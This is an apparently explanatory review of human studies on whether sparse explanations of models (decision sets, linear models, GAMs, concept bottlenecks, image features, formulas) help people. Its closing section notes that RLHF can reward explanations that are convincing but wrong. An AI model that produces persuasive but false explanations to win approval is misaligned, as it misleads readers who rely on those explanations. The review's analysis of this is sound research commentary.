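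The score measures a narrow skill. Most of the ten active passages activate the neuron strongly, so a description can score well without accounting for weak activity. The even split between active and silent passages also makes sorting easier than it would be in ordinary text. Suppose sorting by a description is correct 86.6% of the time for both kinds, but only 100 of 10,000 passages activate the neuron. Sorting would then select about 87 of those 100 and about 1,330 silent passages, so only about 6% of the selected passages would activate the neuron.

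Absorption would also be hard to detect this way. The description "words that start with S" fits every passage that activates the S unit, and ten non-activating passages drawn from ordinary text would rarely include the word "short". The unit could therefore get a nearly perfect score even though it fails to activate on "short".

The sorting test also doesn't measure whether a neuron affects the model's output, or whether someone who reads descriptions of a dozen neurons can work out what they do together. Korznikov and colleagues examined the first question separately by finding small groups of neurons that reproduce a prediction. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, 50 or fewer neurons preserved at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, with a median of 12 neurons. They cite earlier work in which automated scores agreed closely with human ratings of neurons, but rating neurons one at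 a time doesn't show that a person could use a group of 12 to predict what the model will do next.

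## Whether sparser explanations are easier for people

The usual argument for sparsity starts from the limits of working memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, which suggests that a reader can cope with an explanation of five parts but not one of 50. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites further psychological evidence, including a 1972 experiment in which people classified objects more slowly when they had to process two dimensions instead of one.

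An explanation on a screen stays visible while someone reads it, so the memory limit applies only to the parts the reader has to combine. A seller who wants to know whether her bathrooms raised the price can find that line in a list of 12 and ignore the other 11. But if she wants to work out the price herself, she has to combine all 12.

One of Miller's items can also contain several parts. The letters CIAFBINSA are three items for a reader who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA, but nine for a reader who doesn't. A designer could therefore make an explanation easier by removing parts or by grouping them under names, but an L1 penalty only removes parts.

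### Rules, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage and colleagues tested both approaches on decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, again to rule out prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand and varied three kinds of complexity:

| Kind of complexity | What varied |
|---|---|
| Model size | 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output |
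| Cognitive chunks | 1, 3 or 5 chunks, either named or written out |
| Repeated terms | The input's features appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules |

A cognitive chunk here is a combination of input conditions that may recur in the rules. If the chunk is explicit, a separate line gives it a name and the rules use that name. If it is implicit, the rules spell out the whole combination each time.

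Each participant did three tasks. In the simulation task, they worked out what the rules recommended for a given alien. In the verification task, they checked whether a suggested meal or medicine fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

There were six experiments, one for each combination of three kinds of complexity and two domains. The researchers recruited 150 people for each, 900 in total, but analysed only 367 because they excluded people who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes over a single question. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules, and others might struggle more with long explanations.

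The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time, in seconds, counting only correct answers.

| Change | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in the outputs | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more cognitive chunk | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Chunks written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input's features | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Counterfactual task instead of simulation, in the model-size experiment | +21.0 | +13.7 |

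Each new chunk added about as much time as five or six extra rules. Moving from simulation to the counterfactual task added as much time as 14 to 18 extra rules, so a decision set short enough for one task may be too long for another.

Naming the chunks slowed people down. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had predicted the opposite in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments. They later suggested that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather read one long line than two short ones. Familiarity may matter too, since "CIA" saves effort because the reader already knows it. These participants had to look up each name and had little chance to learn any because the terms changed from question to question. Schmid and colleagues, in a 2016 study that Lage and colleagues cite, found that intermediate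 concepts sometimes speed up simulation if people recognise them. A house seller would probably find "off-street parking" easier than "garage or driveway", but she would have to look up a label such as "factor 3".

Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this made any difficulty show up in response times instead. The experiments therefore don't show how many mistakes people would make with a long explanation and a deadline. Accuracy did depend on the task. In the model-size experiment, the odds of a correct answer in the counterfactual task were at most about a quarter of those in the simulation task.

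The paper's text reports that model size significantly affected response time only in the recipe domain, but the p-values in its results table show a significant effect only in the clinical domain. After correction for the table's 66 tests, a p-value has to be below about 0.0008 to be significant. Both clinical values are below 0.0001, while the recipe values are 0.0032 for rules and 0.0378 for output terms. The text and table disagree in the same way about several other effects, so the paper probably swaps the domain names in either the text or the table. This makes little difference to a designer, since longer decision sets took more time in both domains.

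### What this means for penalties on overlapping rules

Earlier work on decision sets penalises overlap between rules, partly to make them easier to read. Lage and colleagues treat this as equivalent to penalising repeated terms. They found no significant effect of repetition on response time, so they suggest focusing on rule length and how the model introduces new concepts.

Their evidence supports giving overlap less weight than new chunks, but it doesn't show that overlap is harmless. The p-value for the clinical estimate implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.3 to 5.1 seconds per repetition. The midpoint is higher than the estimated time added by an extra rule. The researchers also wrote only one decision set for each combination of settings, so an unusually easy or difficult set could have affected the estimates.

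Overlap can cause another problem that reading time doesn't measure. Suppose one rule predicts a high price for houses near a station and another predicts a low price for houses with old roofs. A house near a station with an old roof satisfies both, and the seller needs to know which prediction to use. A designer might still penalise overlaps where the rules' predictions conflict, while allowing rules to share terms when their predictions agree.

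### Few or many features on screen

In four experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were best at predicting the output of the two-feature model with visible coefficients, but did not follow its predictions more closely. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two- and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions, with their coefficients either visible or hidden, so only the presentation of the model differed.

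In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied 10 apartments and then assessed 12 more. For each of the 12, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A control group estimated prices without a model.

People were better at predicting the two-feature model's output, which fits the memory argument. They only had to multiply the floor area and the number of bathrooms by their coefficients and add the results to a constant, while the eight-feature model has eight products to add. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than people who saw none. Seeing the coefficients therefore seems to help only when there are few of them.

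People would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model more closely, because their own estimates were less accurate than the model's. The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's estimate after giving their own. It again found no meaningful difference between the two-feature model with visible coefficients and the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients.

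Seeing the model's coefficients even made it harder for people to catch mistakes. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected these prices less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the strange layouts, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual apartments. Among those participants, seeing the coefficients made almost no difference.

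In the third experiment, people estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who could see the coefficients also corrected mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The researchers think making an estimate first helped people notice the odd layouts. Both changes alter the interface, and a sparsity penalty would produce neither. If a seller's house has an unusual layout, a warning that the model may misprice it could help her more than a shorter list of scores.

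### Evidence for longer explanations

Other studies have found advantages in more detail. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the completeness and truthfulness of a recommendation system's explanations. Completeness was important for building an accurate mental model of the system. Lage and colleagues also cite Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) as evidence that people can find larger models more interpretable. The medical case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees comes from Lavrač (1999).

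These findings do not conflict with the case for sparsity, because the studies measured different things. Lage and colleagues mainly measured how long people took to apply a set of rules. Someone building a mental model of a recommendation system needs to know what else affects it, even if the explanation takes longer to read. The doctors expressed a preference, which may not match their speed or accuracy.

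Another medical example shows why completeness can matter. Researchers inspecting a model of pneumonia risk found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, which lowered their death rate in the data. An explanation limited to the two or three strongest features might have left out asthma, and its readers would then have missed the error.

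A longer rule may also seem more plausible. The rule "large houses near the station with a new roof are expensive" describes fewer houses than "houses near the station are expensive", but it gives the reader more reasons to believe it. A doctor may prefer a longer tree because it mentions the tests she would have ordered herself. Her preference would then show that the tree resembles her reasoning, but not that she could use it more accurately.

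In a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, which Lage and colleagues cite, overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A designer who picks the explanations doctors say they trust could therefore end up with longer explanations and doctors who accept too many wrong recommendations.

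### Whether the listed concepts are correct

A more recent study tested whether people trust sparser explanations of image classifiers. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, examined concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then classify the image from those scores. Their metric, also called Clarity, is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

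$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/S + 1/P + 1/A}$$

Here $S$ is sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image. $P$ is precision, the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked as present, and $A$ is classification accuracy. A low value for any of these lowers the Clarity score substantially. For example, two of the bird classifiers had almost the same sparsity (0.96 and 0.97) and accuracy (0.76 and 0.77), but their precision was 0.18 and 0.54, so their Clarity scores were 0.38 and 0.72.

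Fifty people each judged 30 examples, drawn from 100 images and eight models. For each example, they saw the image's active concepts and how much each contributed to the classification, then rated how likely it was that the model had classified the bird correctly. Across the eight models, the average rating had a correlation of 0.63 with sparsity (p = 0.093). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.93, so the result is compatible with a very strong relationship or with none.

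Precision correlated much more strongly with trust, at 0.94, and Clarity reached 0.97. Removing sparsity from the Clarity formula barely changed its correlation. Much of this pattern probably comes from a gap between two groups of models. Models that had learned the concepts from human labels had an average trust rating of 0.79 on a scale from −2 to 2, while those that relied on a general vision-language model to recognise the concepts averaged −0.03. In the paper's main results for birds, the two groups had similar sparsity, but precision was 0.33 to 0.54 in the models trained on labels and 0.15 to 0.20 in the others. Any measure that separated these groups would correlate well with trust, so the study is stronger evidence that people notice wrong concepts than that the Clarity formula is right.

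In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a cactus wren, one model listed 12 concepts, six of which matched the annotations. Another listed 27, only two of which matched. Because the shorter list was also more accurate, participants could be reacting to accuracy as well as brevity, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Shortening a list of concepts doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are correct. When Panousis and Marcos kept only the four highest-scoring concepts per image, 80% were correct in the model trained on labels but only 22% in the vision-language version, and both models classified fewer than a quarter of the birds correctly. With 64 concepts, the model trained on labels classified 71% of the birds correctly, but only 38% of its listed concepts were correct.

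"Trust" in this study means believing that the classification is right, whether or not it is. Trust did not correlate significantly with the models' actual accuracy (the correlation was −0.47). A useful explanation should raise trust in correct classifications and lower it in wrong ones, but a model's average trust rating cannot show whether that happened.

### Recognising features inside image models

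Researchers have also run human studies on the internal features of neural networks, where sparsity methods aim to produce units that each respond to one thing. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with dictionary features in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. The factorisation approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few patterns without negative numbers, and the results tend to be sparse even without an L1 penalty.

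Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or dictionary feature and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with similar contrasting images | 76.2% | 85.1% |
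| VGG16, with similar contrasting images | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments used contrasting images from similar categories because people can pass the original test without understanding the feature. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can reject the new image that shows a monkey without knowing what the feature responds to. The researchers judged that this change only partly solved the problem.

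Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later confirmed this flaw with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating images with images that activated the feature only moderately and so revealed little about it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for another model. Scores from this kind of test therefore overstate how well people understand a feature, by an amount that varies between models.

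Dictionary features kept their advantage when the contrasting images were better matched, but sparsity may not be the cause. For each neuron, the researchers learned ten patterns from the 300 images that activated it most, and used the pattern that was most often the strongest. This pattern captures the most common theme in those images, so it should be easier to recognise than the neuron's full mixture of themes. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, 2025) reports that principal components were also significantly more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most, and their definition doesn't require them to be sparse. Changing which directions people look at may therefore help even without a sparsity penalty.

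The dictionary features in ResNet50 were also spread across more neurons than those in VGG16, yet people recognised them more often. With only two networks, this could easily be a coincidence, but it does not support a penalty that limits each feature to a few neurons.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image choice with harder tasks. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders on six image models and showed people images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. People then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

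All six autoencoders kept 38 units active for each patch of an image, so none of the differences between the models came from the number of active units. What did predict understanding was whether a feature was active in a small region of the image or across most of it. The researchers measured this with the Hoyer index, which for a heatmap of $n$ pixels is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

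With four pixels, the sparsity index is 1 when only one is active, about 0.59 when two are equally active, and 0 when all four are equally active. The models' average index had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well people located features and 0.99 with how well their descriptions matched the images. A feature that is active only on wheels is easier for people to identify than one that is active across a whole street scene, because it gives them something specific to point at.

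These correlations rest on six models that differ in many other ways. Models that grouped objects into broad categories the way people do also had more understandable features, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset. Training the same model with and without a penalty on spread-out activity would better test whether concentrated activity causes the improvement, but the study did not include this comparison.

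People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least on what the features were. Asking people whether a feature makes sense would have made DINOv2 look like the easiest model to interpret.

### Matching the sparsity to the task

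Putting these results together with the auditing experiment on imaginary aliens gives a different recommendation for each task.

| What the person has to do | What helped | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a set of rules | Fewer rules and fewer new concepts | Whether people make fewer mistakes |
| Predict a linear model's output | Two visible coefficients instead of eight | How performance changes between two and eight |
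| Notice that a prediction is wrong | A warning about unusual inputs | Whether any kind of sparsity helps |
| Check for a forbidden feature | A complete list of scores | How long the list can get before people miss the feature |
| Judge whether an image classification is right | Correct concepts, probably | Whether a shorter list improves these judgements |
| Recognise a feature inside an image model | Activity in a small part of the image, probably | Whether training for this would help |

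A penalty on the number of features has the best support when someone has to calculate with all of them. For example, showing two or three coefficients is reasonable for a seller who wants to estimate how the model would price her house after an extension. If she instead wants to check how the model treats her new roof, an interface could keep the complete list of coefficients and let her search it, which would save reading time without deleting anything.

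For rules, the results favour limiting unfamiliar concepts before limiting length. Shortening a decision set by inventing five new terms may make it slower to use, even though its rule count improves.

None of these studies measured how people's performance changed when only the weight on a sparsity penalty varied. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared only two model sizes. A designer can conclude that two visible coefficients are easier to use than eight, but can't tell whether cutting the number from five to three would help enough to justify what the explanation leaves out.

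## Building human measurements into the objective

A designer who knows that bars are quicker to read than curves still needs to know how many bars take as much effort as one curve. Researchers have two ways to get such numbers from people. They can measure people once, fit a formula to the results and use it to choose or train later models, or they can measure people on candidate models while the search is running. A fitted formula takes almost no effort to reuse, but it may not hold for another chart or task. Measuring people during the search lets the designer test the task that matters, but every candidate needs a user study.

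### Counting the parts of a chart

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, fitted a formula for charts that explain house prices. They started from generalised additive models (GAMs), which predict a price by adding up one curve per feature:

$$\hat y = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

A seller would see this model as a grid of line charts. The line for distance to the station might fall steeply over the first kilometre and then level off. A sparse linear model gives each feature it keeps a single slope, which can be drawn as one bar but can't show the levelling off. COGAM mixes the two, giving some features a curve and others a bar, and leaving out the rest.

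To measure how much there is to read, the researchers used an idea from the psychology of graphs. People take in a line chart as a series of trends, and each change of direction starts a new visual chunk. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks, while a curve that only rises has one, even if it bends. The load of the whole display is proportional to

$$C + \alpha L + \beta B$$

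where $C$ is the number of chunks in all the curves, $L$ is the number of straight lines drawn as line charts, and $B$ is the number of bars. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much a straight line or a bar costs compared with one chunk of a curve.

### Searching for accurate charts with a low load

The chunk count plays no part in fitting the curves. For that, the researchers penalise bending:

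$$\min \; \sum_n \Big(y_n - \sum_i f_i(x_{ni})\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \int f_i''(t)^2\,dt$$

The integral is large when a curve's slope changes quickly, so a larger $\lambda$ gives smoother curves. Bending is an imperfect surrogate for the number of chunks. The penalty is large for a curve that drops sharply and then levels off, even though it has only one chunk, and small for a shallow ripple with many chunks.

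The designer uses the chunk count to choose among fitted models. With 12 features, each of which can be a curve, a straight line or absent, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, combinations. The search avoids most of them by fixing the order in which features change. It first drops the features that individually carry the least information about the price, and it first straightens those whose relationship with the price is closest to a line. Only the numbers of curves, lines and absent features can then vary, which leaves 91 combinations. The search fits a model for each and records its accuracy and load.

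Ranking features one at a time can waste space in the explanation. If the model receives floor area from both the agent and the land registry, both copies will rank near the top, so the search will keep the duplicate and drop a more useful feature.

Abdul and colleagues tried the search on four datasets. On two, it found models about as accurate as the full GAM, with a load about as low as the sparse linear model's. On a third, reducing the load also reduced accuracy. On house prices from Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was already slightly more accurate than the full GAM, so the curves offered little benefit.

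### Fitting the count to reading times

To estimate the weights, the researchers timed 305 people, each studying one of 27 displays. The displays had 4, 8 or 12 features, and the share of features shown as curves ranged from none to all. Participants knew that the display would disappear before they answered questions about it, so the "reading time" measures how long they took to memorise it. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,318 people who attempted the study passed the screening, which included a test of chart reading.

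With $N$ as the number of curves, the fitted equation was

$$\log t = 0.385N - 0.073C + 0.071L + 0.049B + \text{other terms}$$

The other terms include the participant's age and accuracy of recall. The whole equation explained only 34% of the variation in log reading time.

The weight on chunks is negative. A curve adds 0.312 to the log time if it has one chunk, 0.093 if it has four, and −0.053 if it has six. According to this equation, adding a six-chunk curve would make the display quicker to read, and an optimiser that minimised the predicted time would make the curves wavier.

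Abdul and colleagues suggest that people process chunks in batches. Another possible explanation is the experiment's design. Almost all the displays had about 3.4 chunks per curve, so the data show little about the effect of changing the number of chunks while the number of curves stays the same.

The researchers then used this near-constant ratio to simplify the equation. They replaced $N$ with $0.293C$, which combines the two curve terms into one:

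$$\log t = 0.039C + 0.071L + 0.048B + \text{other terms}$$

(The paper prints the number of curves in place of $C$ here, but the substitution makes sense only for chunks.)

### Six bars or two curves

Suppose the designer has to choose between showing the seller six bars or two curves with four chunks each. The two equations give opposite answers:

| Equation | Six bars | Two curves |
|---|---|---|
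| Fitted | $6 \times 0.049 = 0.294$ | $2 \times 0.385 - 8 \times 0.073 = 0.186$ |
| Simplified | $6 \times 0.048 = 0.288$ | $8 \times 0.039 = 0.312$ |

If the logarithms are natural, the fitted equation predicts that the bars take 11% longer to read than the curves, while the simplified equation predicts that the curves take 2% longer. Both equations are based on data from the same 305 people. They agree for curves with about 3.4 chunks, but each extra chunk lowers the fitted equation's estimate and raises the simplified equation's. At four chunks, the difference is already large enough to reverse the choice between bars and curves.

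One of the published weights also appears to be inconsistent with the simplified equation. Dividing the equation by the coefficient for chunks should give each item's weight relative to one chunk. For a straight line this is 0.071/0.039, or about 1.82, which agrees with the reported $\alpha$ of 1.83. For a bar it is 0.048/0.039, or about 1.23, but the paper reports a $\beta$ of 0.686. This is close to 0.048/0.071, so the researchers may have mistakenly divided by the coefficient for straight lines.

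Seven bars count the same as 4.8 chunks with the reported weight, but 8.6 chunks with the recalculated one. The two curves have eight chunks, so the choice between them and seven bars depends on which weight the designer uses. The error doesn't affect the researchers' conclusion that a bar is quicker to read than a straight line on its own chart, because both values of $\beta$ are below $\alpha$.

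### Whether wavier curves take more effort

A later study gives better evidence about chunks. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading individual curves, without labels, on a nine-point scale. Across 144 curves, effort rose with the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks})$$

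A second kink adds 0.56 points, while a twelfth adds only 0.11. Visual chunks predicted the ratings almost as well as kinks did. These results contradict the negative weight in COGAM's fitted equation. They also suggest that the fixed penalty per chunk in the simplified equation overstates the effort of reading very wavy curves.

The kink formula explains 86% of the variation in effort, but this figure isn't comparable with COGAM's 34%. Kruschel and colleagues averaged at least 12 ratings for each curve, which removes much of the variation between people, whereas Abdul and colleagues fitted individual reading times. When participants had to choose the more demanding of two curves, the formula matched 75% of their choices and scored the curves equally in another 9%.

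Kruschel and colleagues suggest using their formula during model development, much as developers use a loss function. They tested single curves, but a GAM displays several. If a designer added up the predicted effort for each curve, a pair with six kinks in one curve and none in the other would score better than a pair with three kinks in each. The study doesn't show whether people would find the first pair easier.

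### What people could do with the charts

Abdul and colleagues also compared COGAM with the two kinds of model it combines, using Boston house prices. They chose a COGAM model with accuracy close to the full GAM's and an estimated load close to the sparse linear model's, so the test shows the method at its best. Each participant saw one of the three explanations. The paper reports 398 participants, although the three groups add up to 381.

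| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time spent studying the display | Sparse linear model and COGAM similar, full GAM slower |
| Reproducing the charts from memory | Sparse linear model and COGAM similar, full GAM worse |
| Matching unlabelled charts to features | No significant difference |
| Self-reported effort | No significant difference |
| What-if questions | Full GAM best, then COGAM, sparse linear model worst |

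In the what-if questions, participants estimated how much the predicted price would change if one feature went from one value to another, and they could see the display again while they answered. They had to subtract one height from another if the display showed a curve, or multiply the slope by the change in the feature if it showed a bar. Some said they struggled with the arithmetic for the bars or with negative slopes. The score compared their answers with the model's, so the linear model probably did badly because people found it hard to apply, not because its price predictions were less accurate.

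A seller wondering whether to add a bathroom is asking a what-if question. A formula fitted to memorising time would lead her designer to choose bars, the display with which people answered such questions worst. The designer could follow the same procedure using errors on what-if questions instead of reading times, and would probably get different weights.

The paper concludes that explanations with a lower load help people form more accurate mental models. The memory results support this, although a display with less in it is also easier to reproduce. The what-if results are evidence against the conclusion.

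The paper also contradicts itself about which explanations people found easier to understand. In its statistical comparison, people rated the sparse linear model and COGAM as easier than the full GAM, but its summary describes the sparse linear model as the hardest of the three. The ease ratings therefore can't help a designer choose between bars and curves.

### Calibrating a score for formulas

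If the explanation is itself a mathematical formula, the usual measure of complexity is the number of symbols. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, replaced this count with a score based on answers from 334 people. The questions asked them to estimate a formula's output or describe how it behaves as one variable changes. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence and fitted

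$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2s - 0.5o - 3.4n - 4.5c$$

Here $s$ is the number of symbols, $o$ is the number of operations, $n$ is the number of operations (such as sines) that go beyond basic arithmetic, and $c$ measures how deeply the operations counted by $n$ are nested.

Adding another variable to a formula introduces two symbols (the variable and a plus sign) and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the sine of a variable introduces only one symbol and one operation, but lowers the score by at least 4.1 because sine isn't an arithmetic operation. A symbol count would penalise the extra variable more than the sine, so minimising symbols can replace a long but easy sum with a short formula that few people can follow.

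Virgolin and colleagues used the score in genetic programming, a search that repeatedly changes and recombines a population of formulas. The search needs no gradient, so it can use the score directly as an objective alongside prediction error. On nine of 13 datasets, the more accurate formulas evolved with the score had significantly lower error than the more accurate ones evolved with the symbol count. These score-evolved formulas were often longer but usually contained fewer non-arithmetic operations.

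Lower error doesn't show that people understand the formulas better. The researchers think the score improved accuracy because it distinguishes more formulas than a symbol count does, which keeps the population varied. They judged the evolved formulas by inspection and didn't test them on people. The search could also use logarithms and exponentials, which the survey didn't include, so applying the score to them means assuming that people find them as hard as the surveyed operations.

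### Timing people during the search

A fitted score can use only the features its designers thought to count. Lage and colleagues avoided this restriction in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* by using people's response times to estimate the prior $p(M)$. This prior should be high for models that people find easy.

They first trained 500 decision trees for each of three datasets and 250 neural networks for a fourth, without involving any people. They considered only models above a chosen accuracy and treated these as about equally good. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the threshold was 95% even though a tree could reach 100%, so the search could select a tree that misclassified one mushroom in 20.

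The researchers score a tree by showing people the tree and the details of a case, then timing how long they take to work out the tree's prediction. The score is the maximum allowed time minus the average response time, so faster answers give a higher score.

Testing all 500 trees this way would be far too expensive, so a Gaussian process estimates the times for untested trees from the times for similar ones. It treats two trees as similar if they give similar importance to the same features. For each untested tree, it produces an expected time $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and people next see the tree with the lowest value of

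$$\mu - \sigma$$

Suppose one tree has an expected time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has an expected time of 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 7. Subtracting the uncertainty gives values of 18 and 16, so people see the second tree next. It will probably be slower, but it has a better chance of being much faster, and testing it also improves the estimates for similar trees.

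### Simulations of optimising the wrong measure

Before testing people, Lage and colleagues simulated what happens when a designer optimises the wrong proxy. They let one of their four complexity counts stand in for the true difficulty for people and treated the others as proxies for it. The best model by one count could rank far down by another, so a designer optimising the wrong count could easily miss the model that people would find easiest.

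They then tested whether a rough measurement of the right quantity would do better. They ranked the models by the true count on a small sample of inputs and compared this with a ranking by a wrong count on 1,000 inputs. On every dataset, the small sample could place the best model closer to the top, although the neural networks needed larger samples than the trees.

This result supports small user studies, but the simulations make them look more reliable than they are. A path has an exact length, while a person may take 15 seconds to answer a question one day and 25 the next. The number of nodes in a tree also doesn't depend on which inputs the researchers sample, so a small sample measures it as accurately as a large one.

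In a further simulation, the search tested only ten models per run. For all four counts, it found better models than choosing ten at random did.

### What the search found with people

Nine machine-learning researchers took part in the mushroom experiment. Seven took part in another experiment, with trees that use census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The search chose ten trees one after another, and each participant answered eight questions about each tree. Participants then answered eight questions about each of two comparison trees, which were the best by existing counts.

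Average response times fell as the search progressed. The search moved towards trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and towards trees that used few features on the census data. It used response times alone, without access to these counts. A designer who had applied the same size penalty to both datasets might have chosen a tree that was harder to use for one of them.

The final trees took people about as long as the comparison trees, so the search didn't find one that was clearly easier than the best tree by an existing count. Its advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which count to use.

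With so few participants, the differences in response time weren't statistically significant. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because the later trees came after dozens of questions. To check this, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became about two seconds faster. They considered this small compared with the differences between trees, but one person's result is weak evidence of how quickly others learn. The contrast between mushrooms and census data comes from a single search on each dataset, and another search might have produced different trees.

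The researchers had hoped to use crowd workers, but the workers' times varied too much. In a pilot study, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree (median 26.9), and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on a second tree with longer paths (median 30.3). Which tree was faster therefore depended on whether the means or the medians were compared. With this much variation, it would take roughly 190 people per tree for a three-second difference to reach twice its standard error. The researchers estimated that one complete search would cost about 1,000 dollars even with groups the size of those in the pilot.

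The machine-learning researchers gave more consistent results because the same people answered questions about every tree, so a slow reader was slow on every tree. But these researchers are unusually familiar with decision trees. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model, who may be more patient than crowd workers.

The human experiments covered only decision trees. A neural network is too complex for someone to work through, so the method would instead time people on small trees that imitate the network around individual inputs. The researchers tested this version only in simulation.

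All the timed questions also asked for the model's prediction. In later experiments on decision sets, people took much longer to answer what-if questions than to give the model's prediction, and the COGAM displays that people used fastest led to some of the worst what-if answers. The method works with any task that researchers can score, so a designer who expects what-if questions should measure those instead.

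### Learning from each user's choices

Asking people which of two models they find easier takes less effort than timing them. Developers also use such choices to train language models on what readers prefer. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to formulas. While genetic programming evolves the formulas, the user sees two at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns from these clicks to predict how interpretable the user will find any formula, and the search uses its predictions as an objective. To reduce the number of clicks needed, the system shows the user the formulas for which the predictions are least certain.

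The clicks therefore influence which formulas the search creates, whereas Lage and colleagues could only choose among models they had already trained. In experiments with 61 people, the network learned very different preferences for different users. Users tended to prefer the resulting formulas to those from searches that used a standard measure.

A preference doesn't show that someone can use a formula correctly. The interface also displayed each formula's size beside it, which may have encouraged people to choose the smaller formula without reading closely. Timing people or checking their answers would avoid this problem but take more of their time.

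Researchers have also tried personalising GAMs, with less success. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, prepared 92 versions of a model that predicts demand for rental bicycles. The versions had similar accuracy but differed in how many features they used and how detailed their curves were. An algorithm chose a version to show, updated its estimates from the user's response and chose again.

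In an experiment with 108 people, some used personalised models and others did not. Users in the personalised group ended up with different versions, but personalisation did not significantly improve the quality of their insights or their ratings of the models. Both groups already reported understanding the models well, which left little room for improvement. The algorithm also chooses partly at random, so it can produce different versions even for people with the same needs. The differences between the final models are therefore weak evidence that users needed different explanations.

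## Training language models to write explanations readers can use

Networks that select passages from a text can be trained with a penalty for each word they select, but this penalty works badly when a language model writes its own explanation. It would favour "good location" over three sentences that tell the seller what to change, and it wouldn't stop the model from mentioning things that had no effect on the answer. Timing readers, which worked for decision trees, doesn't solve this, because people can read a fluent but false paragraph quickly.

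Researchers have instead rewarded models according to how readers respond to the text:

| Reward | What the reader does | What a high reward leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Rates the text or picks the better of two | Whether the answer is right |
| Checkability | Judges whether the answer is right | Whether the text describes how the model got there |
| Simulatability | Predicts the model's answers to other questions | Whether those answers are any good |

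During training, the "reader" is usually another model.

### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An explanation can therefore receive a high score because it is convincing, even if it is wrong.

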